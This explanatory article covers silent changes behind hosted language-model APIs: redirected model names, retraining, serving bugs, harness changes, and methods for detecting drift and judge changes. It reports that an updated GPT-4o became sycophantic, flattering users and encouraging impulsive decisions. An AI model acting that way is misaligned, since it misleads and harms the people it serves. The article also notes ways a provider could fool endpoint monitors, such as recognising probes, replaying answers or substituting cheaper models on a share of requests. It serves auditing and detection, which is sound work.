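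Aider, a coding tool with a public benchmark, published a cost for the 03-25 model that it later couldn't correct, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025). Aider had reported that running the benchmark cost \$6.32, which was too low because a software library had left reasoning tokens out of its counts. Aider couldn't rerun the benchmark to get the true cost because the model was no longer available. The 05-06 version cost about \$37. According to the thread, the redirect had left Aider unable to correct its published results, but Aider's statement casts no doubt on the accuracy score.

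Aider had recorded the exact version of its code, so it could rebuild the April setup and trace the error to the library. Stored responses might have let it correct the cost as well. Willison (2025), in *llm-gemini 0.19.1*, describes a similar bug and explains that Gemini returns separate counts for reasoning tokens and the rest of the output. If Aider had saved both counts for every response, it could have added them up without running the model again.

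The original model may still have been available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers in the forum thread tested the same dated names there, using a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero. The 03-25 outputs were completely different from the 05-06 outputs, and they matched those of an experimental endpoint that Google hadn't redirected. The match is the stronger evidence, because one model can give different outputs to identical requests, while a match is much harder to explain by chance. The same dated name apparently led to different models on two Google services.

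### Were previews ever meant to be stable?

Some developers in the thread defended Google, which had warned in its documentation that preview models could change or disappear without notice. One called it "completely unrealistic" to hold previews to the standards of stable models. Critics replied that a date in a model's name is pointless if it doesn't identify a version, and that benchmarks rely on previews because the stable models can come out months later.

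Google's stated terms probably allowed the redirect, but they justify withdrawing a preview better than redirecting it. When a provider withdraws a model, requests fail and the customer knows at once. After a redirect, the customer gets plausible answers from a different model, and anyone running a benchmark may publish the results under the wrong model name. One developer in the thread said they would have preferred the endpoint to go offline.

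The defence also doesn't cover some of Google's later redirects. On 8 October 2026 Google began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` and `gemini-3.5-flash` to newer models, which is why Humanity's First Exam left out 3.5 Flash. Both replaced models were "generally available", Google's status for finished models, and 3.7 Flash had been out for only eight weeks. Google's changelog has no earlier entry announcing either change. The names contain a version number rather than a date, but a customer could still reasonably expect a request for 3.7 Flash to go to that version.

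Notice periods have varied too. In June 2025 Google gave three weeks' warning before redirecting the 05-06 model. Its documentation later promised at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview, according to a passage quoted in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*. In 2026 Google announced the shutdown of `gemini-3-pro-preview` only 11 days ahead, then pointed the name to version 3.1.

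A reseller can also switch the model. Vercel, a hosting company, sells access to other companies' models. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer reported that the `gemini-3-pro` it was selling behaved like 3.1 Pro in the customer's own benchmarks. Vercel confirmed that it had rerouted requests to spare customers an outage, and said it would email them about such changes in future.

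A provider can withdraw a model from some customers and not others. In September 2026, Google limited its 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. An outside auditor who hadn't can't check an old result on those models.

### Retrained weights

Further training can change a model's behaviour a lot, and a badly chosen test can exaggerate the change. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

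*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime. It also tested 500 composite numbers and found that, for both primes and composites, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors. Always answering "prime" scores 100% on a set of primes and always answering "composite" scores zero, but both score 50% on an even mix.

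GPT-4 also seemed to have got worse at writing code, because the researchers had checked only whether its whole output would run, and the June version put extra text around the code. When they later removed that text and checked the code itself, they found that GPT-4 had improved from 50% to 70% between versions. They also added composite numbers to the prime-number test, and accuracy still fell, though by less than before, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of this fall to the June version more often ignoring a request to reason step by step.

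The choice of numbers and the output format produced much of the reported collapse. The model's behaviour did change, though. The prompt had asked for code alone, and a product that ran the March version's output directly would have broken in June. But the researchers compared two named snapshots, so their results aren't evidence of a silent update.

The contract benchmark could mislead in the same way. If every contract in it gave the company a right to leave early, a new model that reported that right in any contract it read would look like an improvement. The benchmark also needs contracts without that right.

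OpenAI's GPT-4o is a clearer case of new weights under an old name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, each involving further training. One update, fully rolled out on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

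The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI released the model because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

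OpenAI then changed the system twice more. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who tested ChatGPT on the Saturday, early on the Monday and on the Wednesday would have tested three different systems, all called GPT-4o.

A benchmark of neutral questions could easily miss a change like this. The contract system might still give the correct notice period when asked for it, but agree with a user who wrongly says, "It's 60 days, isn't it?" If staff ask questions that way, the benchmark needs some questions that contain a wrong suggestion.

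### Compression and serving faults

A provider can make a model cheaper to run by quantizing it, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. Customers seldom learn what precision they are getting. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of individual models. For example, Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision.

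Faults in the serving software can make answers worse even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first.

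A separate misconfiguration occasionally made the model produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips. It sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. Whether this happened depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

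The effect also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms.

Suppose the contract system makes one request per contract and misrouting lowers its accuracy on the affected contracts by 30 points. Misrouting 16% of requests would affect 64 of the 400 contracts and lower the score by 4.8 points, nearly all of the contract team's drop. Misrouting 0.8% would affect about three contracts and lower the score by about a quarter of a point, far less than the ordinary variation between two runs. Whether a team saw a large drop would therefore depend on whether it tested during a bad hour or a month earlier.

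Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid them. It has since developed more sensitive tests, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. Anthropic also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

### Prompts, reasoning effort and memory

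In April 2026 Anthropic traced another set of complaints to the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
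| Earlier reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less capable at medium effort but much faster. A message inside the product explained the change to users, but an automated benchmark run would have ignored it.

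The reasoning was deleted because of a bug. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

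Benchmarks usually start each item in a fresh session, so most would not have triggered this bug, but users also return to idle sessions. Willison (2026) reported having 11 sessions open that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The new line in the system prompt limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and immediately removed the line.

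The changes affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. A customer who ran a benchmark on 13 April, between the second repair and the new prompt, would have found nothing wrong.

None of these changes affected the API, so they wouldn't have affected the contract team's system if the team's own code called the model directly and set the reasoning effort in every request. They could have affected a system built on the Agent SDK, even though the model's name and weights stayed the same. This is one reason to store the harness version with the baseline. The team should also set important options itself rather than accept defaults.

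### How a small change spreads through an agent

A change too small to notice in one answer can substantially reduce how often an agent completes tasks with many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each step works 98% of the time, the agent completes $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of its tasks. At 97% per step, it completes $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, so it fails about one more task in every eight.

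By the same arithmetic, if the contract system took 20 such steps per contract, a drop from 88% to 83% would mean that reliability per step had fallen from about 99.4% to 99.1%. A provider that tested single steps could easily miss a difference of 0.3 points.

Recovery softens the effect. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps, a step with reliability $p$ works out in the end with probability

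$$1-(1-p)(1-r)$$

With 20 steps, the share of tasks completed is then:

| Share of errors repaired | 98% reliability per step | 97% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 54% |
| Half | 82% | 74% |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 94% |

Agents can recover most easily from mistakes that produce a visible sign, such as an error message or a failed test. A coding agent that misspells a function name will usually get an error when it runs the program. But if the contract system overlooks an amendment, every later step can run without errors and lead to the wrong date.

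Recovery also takes extra steps, so a decline may appear first as higher costs and longer running times. One change can damage both reliability and recovery. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning, as Claude Code did, may make more mistakes and be worse at spotting them. If reliability per step fell from 98% to 97% and the share of errors repaired fell from 90% to 50%, the share of tasks completed would drop from 96% to 74%.

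Real steps aren't fully independent, which can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. When one cause, such as a misconfigured server, makes many steps of the same run fail, the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, all 20 steps always succeed or fail together, and an agent with 98% reliability per step completes 98% of its tasks.

### Changing models in mid-conversation

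A provider can also update a model or reroute requests partway through a task, so that one model continues another's work. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested this with nine models. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. They compared the result with conversations that the second model had written throughout. They did this for all 72 ordered pairs of different models, with 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks.

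On Multi-IF, where instructions accumulate over three turns, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 points. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it raised or lowered scores by about 4 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect (18 of 72 on Multi-IF and 16 of 72 on CoQA), whereas chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

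GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored 13 points higher on Multi-IF when it took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it wrote every response itself. Part of this gain may come from the stronger model's earlier turns, because the score depends on the instructions from all three turns. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, scored nearly 8 points lower when it took over from GPT-5 nano.

CoQA gives a better idea of why switching models can hurt, because the passage stays in view throughout and the second model always has the evidence it needs. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stays consistent with the first model's answers instead of going back to the passage. An agent working on a contract might likewise rely on a notice period that another model misread ten steps earlier.

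The experiment used models that differ more than successive versions usually do, so it may overstate the effect of an ordinary update. Switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference on CoQA, but some changed Multi-IF scores by about 10 points. Khraishi and colleagues advise recording which model wrote each turn. Before a planned change, a team can also replay old conversations up to a certain point and let the new model continue them.

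### Linking a published evaluation to the served model

Providers publish evaluations of their own models, but customers can't confirm that these describe the model they are calling. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review of public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, checked for three things needed to link an evaluation to the served model: a named version of the evaluated model, a version identifier in the API's responses, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit how far the old one applies. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

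Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with nine developers:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Names with a date or version | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to check that the API serves the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

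Anthropic is a partial exception. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't explain how these correspond to the names developers request, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. One person did all the scoring for the table, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score.

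Both reviews show how much customers have to trust providers, but because they measure what companies disclose, they don't show that any company served a different model from the one it evaluated. Customers could detect Google's redirect from a response only because Google's servers reported the version correctly. Customers can't independently check that field, and it usually doesn't cover the system prompt, the safety classifiers or the numerical precision.

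A stronger check is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer who recorded the hash in May could request the same version in July.

Testing from outside can fill part of the gap, but the terms of service may prohibit it. Six of the nine developers either ban benchmarking explicitly or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Only Cohere, which has one of the highest transparency scores in Abraham and Bucknall's ranking, has an explicit ban. The contract team should check its providers' terms before it sets up regular tests.

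## Monitoring a hosted model between audits

The contract team learned in July that its results had changed, but it doesn't know on which day. Running all 400 contracts daily would show this, but it would be expensive. A cheaper method is to send the endpoint a few fixed requests on a schedule, compare the responses with earlier ones and raise an alarm when they differ. This can show that something behind the endpoint changed and roughly when, but usually not whether the contract system got worse.

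### Repeating benchmark questions

The team could rerun a small part of its benchmark every day. This measures what the team cares about, but the cost adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost \$5 a day.

Changes also take longer to detect with a small set of questions. Given the run-to-run variation the contract team measured in May, the score on 40 contracts would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The team would need about six daily runs before the change and six after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall. A daily set of 40 is still useful for catching an outright failure, such as a broken output format.

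### Comparing sampled texts

Other methods test only whether answers have changed, not whether they are correct. One reason for them is that a provider could save money by covertly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and customers who see only the outputs would struggle to notice (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of texts written in response to the same prompts. They count the positions at which two texts have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, a text from May should match a text from July about as well as it matches another text from May. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that two May texts match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two July texts, but a May text and a July text match at only 9. The distance between the collections is

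$$12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$$

For an unchanged model, the distance between the two months' texts would be close to zero. The user then repeatedly shuffles the texts between the months at random and checks how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the original one.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten texts for each, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had been compressed or altered to watermark their outputs. It could also detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, even though the prompts only asked it to continue Wikipedia passages. Because training on one subject can shift a model's outputs on another, a probe (a request sent only for monitoring) doesn't have to resemble the user's own task.

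In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than \$1 per audit. Eleven produced different text than Meta's published weights did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded the company.

A hosted model's outputs can change without getting worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

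The Llama audit also depended on having Meta's weights as a trusted reference. With a closed model, users can only compare an endpoint's output with its earlier output. They may detect a change since May, but they can't tell whether May's model was the advertised one. Users who have the weights can run stricter tests. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the provider and the user generate text with the same random seed, the output of an endpoint running the advertised model can differ very little from that of the user's own copy.

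*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that uses text comparison continuously. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence from one test to the next. Leshin, Shah and colleagues made five kinds of change to a model they hosted. Stability Monitor detected four of the five at the next test, including a new version and a compressed one. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 tests to detect.

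### Tracking token probabilities

A model's text shows only which token was picked at each step, but some APIs also return the logarithms of the likeliest tokens' probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use these in a method called log-probability tracking:

1. Send the same short prompt repeatedly, for example once an hour, and request one token of output with its log probabilities. The researchers' prompt is the letter "x".
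2. Average each token's log probability over an earlier period and a later one. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. APIs return only the likeliest 5 to 20 tokens, so a token missing from one response gets the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences.
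4. Use a permutation test to judge whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average in May | Average in July | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.36 | −0.51 | 0.15 |
| B | −1.61 | −1.27 | 0.34 |
| C | −2.66 | −2.53 | 0.13 |

The test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right| = \frac{0.15 + 0.34 + 0.13}{3} \approx 0.21$$

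where $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s averages in the two periods.

If nothing changed, it shouldn't matter which responses came from May and which from July. The permutation test therefore pools all the responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.21 or more, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

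To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, in amounts that range from tiny to drastic. They applied it to five open-weight models and compared three methods. The accuracy measure below is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of changed and unchanged models:

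| Method | Accuracy on TinyChange | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | \$332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | \$146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | \$0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when half the weights were gone. LoRA, a common form of light retraining that changes the weights much less, was hard for all three methods to detect. The models tested had at most 8 billion weights, so the accuracy may differ for the much larger ones that companies usually rent.

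The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and hourly sampling. For log-probability tracking, \$0.14 pays for one request an hour. The tests on TinyChange used ten responses from each period, so at that rate it would take about ten hours after a change to collect enough for a comparison.

### The field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for over four months in 2025. They needed a strict alarm rule because, at the usual 5% significance level, hourly tests would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. They compared each 24 hours of responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so small shifts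 did not trigger an alarm.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. A host can change how it serves an open-weight model even though the published weights stay the same. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

They watched some endpoints for longer than others, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was 37/42.8, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate $r$, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

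$$1 - e^{-rt} = 1 - e^{-0.86 \times 0.5} \approx 0.35$$

or 35% in six months. But few customers face the average rate, because providers differed so much:

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Chance of a change in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 67% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 34% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 16% |
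| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A Fireworks customer who relied on the 35% figure would underestimate the risk by about half, and an OpenAI customer would probably overestimate it. The average also depends on which endpoints the researchers watched, and Chutes alone accounts for 30% of the observation time.

The rates for individual providers are rough too. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but a true rate of 0.43 changes per endpoint per year would produce that result about 5% of the time, and it would mean a 19% chance that a given endpoint changes within six months. This calculation assumes that endpoints change independently, although one hardware change could affect many of a provider's endpoints at once. The study has no estimates for Anthropic or Google because neither is among the ten providers.

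The researchers also couldn't confirm that the 37 alarms reflected real changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most APIs don't return probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from output text alone by choosing prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities. They call these prompts border inputs and the method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

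The method works because a low temperature magnifies small differences between tokens. A model gives each token a score, and at temperature $T$ a gap of $\delta$ between two tokens' scores makes the higher-scoring one $e^{\delta/T}$ times as likely as the other. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model separates their scores by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the likelier token's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. If the gap had started at 1, the model would have picked the same token virtually every time before and after the change, so an ordinary prompt at low temperature reveals almost nothing about the change.

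At a temperature of zero, rounding can make a model alternate between two nearly tied tokens, even though exact ties should be very rare. Users can find these border inputs by trying random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The researchers' set-up samples five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every later check. An unchanged, evenly split prompt will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. All five would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

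On a nine-model version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.9 for \$2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.88 for \$67 a year. Log-probability tracking scored slightly higher than B3IT where it was available.

The researchers also ran B3IT daily on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, and it flagged lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but with so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5. Hourly checks on these mostly inexpensive endpoints would have cost an average of \$0.52 per endpoint per year.

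One of the eight has a public explanation. According to its changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* argues that small changes are fine if providers disclose them, because users can then check their applications.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. Researchers searched 131 low-cost endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included models that had to reason first. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. Border inputs also rarely carry over to a different model, so users may have to search for new ones after a change. Stability Monitor doesn't require a new search because it uses the same prompts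 for every model, but it sends far more requests.

### What monitoring can miss or misread

Log-probability tracking is the most limited in where it can be used. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter. At the prices used in the study, this would raise the yearly cost from \$0.14 to about \$1.70. That is still cheap, but a provider could stop returning probabilities altogether.

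All these methods can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had changed hardware suppliers after a machine failed. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists other choices an honest provider may make without documenting them, including the temperature, the default system prompt and the serving software. An audit that compares an endpoint with only one reference set-up can mistake any of these for a different model.

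Some audits try to distinguish a swapped model from a change in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. But it also flagged a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort 61% of the time. That would be a false alarm for someone looking for a swapped model, but the contract team would want to know about it, because less reasoning could lower the model's accuracy.

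A change that affects only some requests is hard to detect. If 16% of requests go to a different model, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing error, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the difference between the two models. To exceed the field study's threshold of 1.0, that difference would have to be more than 6, a factor of over 500 in probability. A dishonest provider could exploit this. *API-TAIL* notes that substituting a cheaper model on a small share of requests saves money while leaving most responses unchanged.

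Providers could also recognise the probes and keep sending them to the old model, or replay stored answers. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot. The log-probability tracking paper argues that this evasion might create inconsistencies that users could detect, and would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. It also reports that prompt length makes little difference to accuracy, so a team can disguise its probes as ordinary questions about contracts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

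A probe sent straight to the endpoint bypasses the rest of the pipeline, so it won't detect an edited prompt, a broken search tool or a new version of the harness. A probe that reads only the first token could also miss a setting that makes answers stop early, and a one-letter prompt won't show that the service has started cutting off the last pages of long contracts. The team could cover some of these cases by sending one long contract through the whole system each day and checking that the output quotes a clause from the last page.

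### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm gives the team a reason to run the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the system has got worse. The team should first repeat the probes a few hours later, to rule out a brief outage, and send a second set of prompts. If the difference persists, it should save the raw responses, check the model version listed in them and the provider's changelog, and ask the provider what changed. It should also note the date, since 24-hour comparison periods usually let the team date an abrupt change to within about a day.

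The team should then run all 400 contracts and compare each result with May's. Until then, it should treat May's score of 88% as unconfirmed for the current system. If a mistake would be expensive, a lawyer can check a sample of the system's answers in the meantime. The judge's endpoint needs its own monitor, and the team should re-score the anchor set if that monitor raises an alarm. At the field study's average rate, monitoring both endpoints would produce fewer than two alarms a year, so the team could follow up every one.

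Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scale of responses for providers. A new system prompt, safety classifier or routing rule would require a logged disclosure. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a large enough shift in capability or in what the model refuses would require a full re-evaluation. They offer numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and no provider has to follow the scheme.

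After investigating, the team records the end of one stable period and the start of the next, and collects a new baseline for the probes. Otherwise, the monitor will keep reporting the same change and may hide a later one. The team should also keep its scheduled audits even if no alarm goes off, because the monitor can miss a change that affects only long contracts or a small share of requests.

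## Telling whether the pipeline or the judge has changed

The contract system's score can fall from 88% to 83% without any of its answers getting worse. In May the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and correcting for its errors put the system's true pass rate at 90.7%. Suppose that by July the judge has become stricter, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. If the system is still right 90.7% of the time, the judge passes

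$$0.907 \times 0.90 + 0.093 \times 0.15 = 0.816 + 0.014 = 0.830$$

or 83%. It now fails about 36 of the 363 correct outputs, up from 18. Correcting July's score with May's error rates would make matters worse, because it would turn a five-point fall that never happened into one of 6.7 points.

### Re-scoring the stored outputs

The simplest diagnosis uses the outputs that the team stored. The July judge grades the May outputs and, if the provider still serves the May judge, that judge grades the July outputs. Together with the two original scores, this fills a two-by-two table. If only the judge has changed, it looks like this:

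| | May judge | July judge |
|---|---|---|
| May outputs | 88% | 83% |
| July outputs | 88% | 83% |

If only the pipeline has changed, the top row is 88% and 88%, and the bottom row is 83% and 83%. If the pipeline and the judge have both changed, the top row might be 88% and 86%, and the bottom row 85% and 83%. In that case, changing the judge lowers the result by two percentage points for either set of outputs, and changing the pipeline lowers it by three under either judge.

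The two changes can also interact. Suppose the July judge requires clause numbers, which the May judge ignored, and the July system no longer cites them. The May outputs all cite their clauses, so both judges give them 88%. The May judge gives the July outputs 88%, but the July judge gives them 83%. Neither change alone would have lowered the score, so the team can't attribute the five-point drop to either one.

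An interaction is easy to miss if the provider has retired the May judge. The team then has only three of the four scores (88%, 88% and 83%), which a decline in the pipeline would also produce. A lawyer has to grade some of the July outputs to find out which happened.

The team could instead have a third model grade both months' outputs, since any difference would then come from the pipeline or from chance. But the third model may be a poor judge, so it needs validating too. Han (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models from three providers re-judge 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between each model's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

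Re-scoring also has to allow for ordinary variation in a judge's verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares two snapshots of Claude Sonnet and warns that the noise from re-running one snapshot can be similar in size to the effect of moving to the next. The contract team should have the July judge grade the May outputs twice. If 12 verdicts differ between those two runs, a difference of 15 between the May and July judges is weak evidence that the judge has changed. As with the original scores, the team should compare verdicts contract by contract.

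Repeating an experiment without re-scoring the earlier outputs leaves the cause of any change uncertain. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as evaluator. Its measure of the evaluator's influence on an agent averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. An update may well be the cause, but a fault in the requests or in the code that reads the replies could also produce eight exact zeros. Having the June evaluator grade material stored in May, and then reading its raw replies, would help distinguish these causes.

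Even a complete two-by-two table doesn't show which judge is right. The July judge may be failing answers that the May judge should have failed. A lawyer can settle this by reading the outputs the judges disagree on, without knowing which judge gave which verdict.

### Swapping versions in peer review

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested this kind of swap on some of the newest models. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's own form. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 10% there, and no paper moved up. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the share fell from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. Re-running the same version on about two dozen papers changed the outcome for five at most. Telling the models to accept roughly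 the top 30% didn't help, and left the two Opus versions 79 points apart on the smaller sample.

A reviewer first writes a critique and then turns it into a rating. To find out which step had changed, Guo removed the ratings from the critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had each model rate both sets. Opus 5.5 wrote harsher critiques. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated the same critiques as an outside judge, it accepted more than a third of the papers based on Opus 4.6's critiques and 1% based on Opus 5.5's. A change in a judge that reasons before giving its verdict can therefore affect what it identifies as well as how severely it marks.

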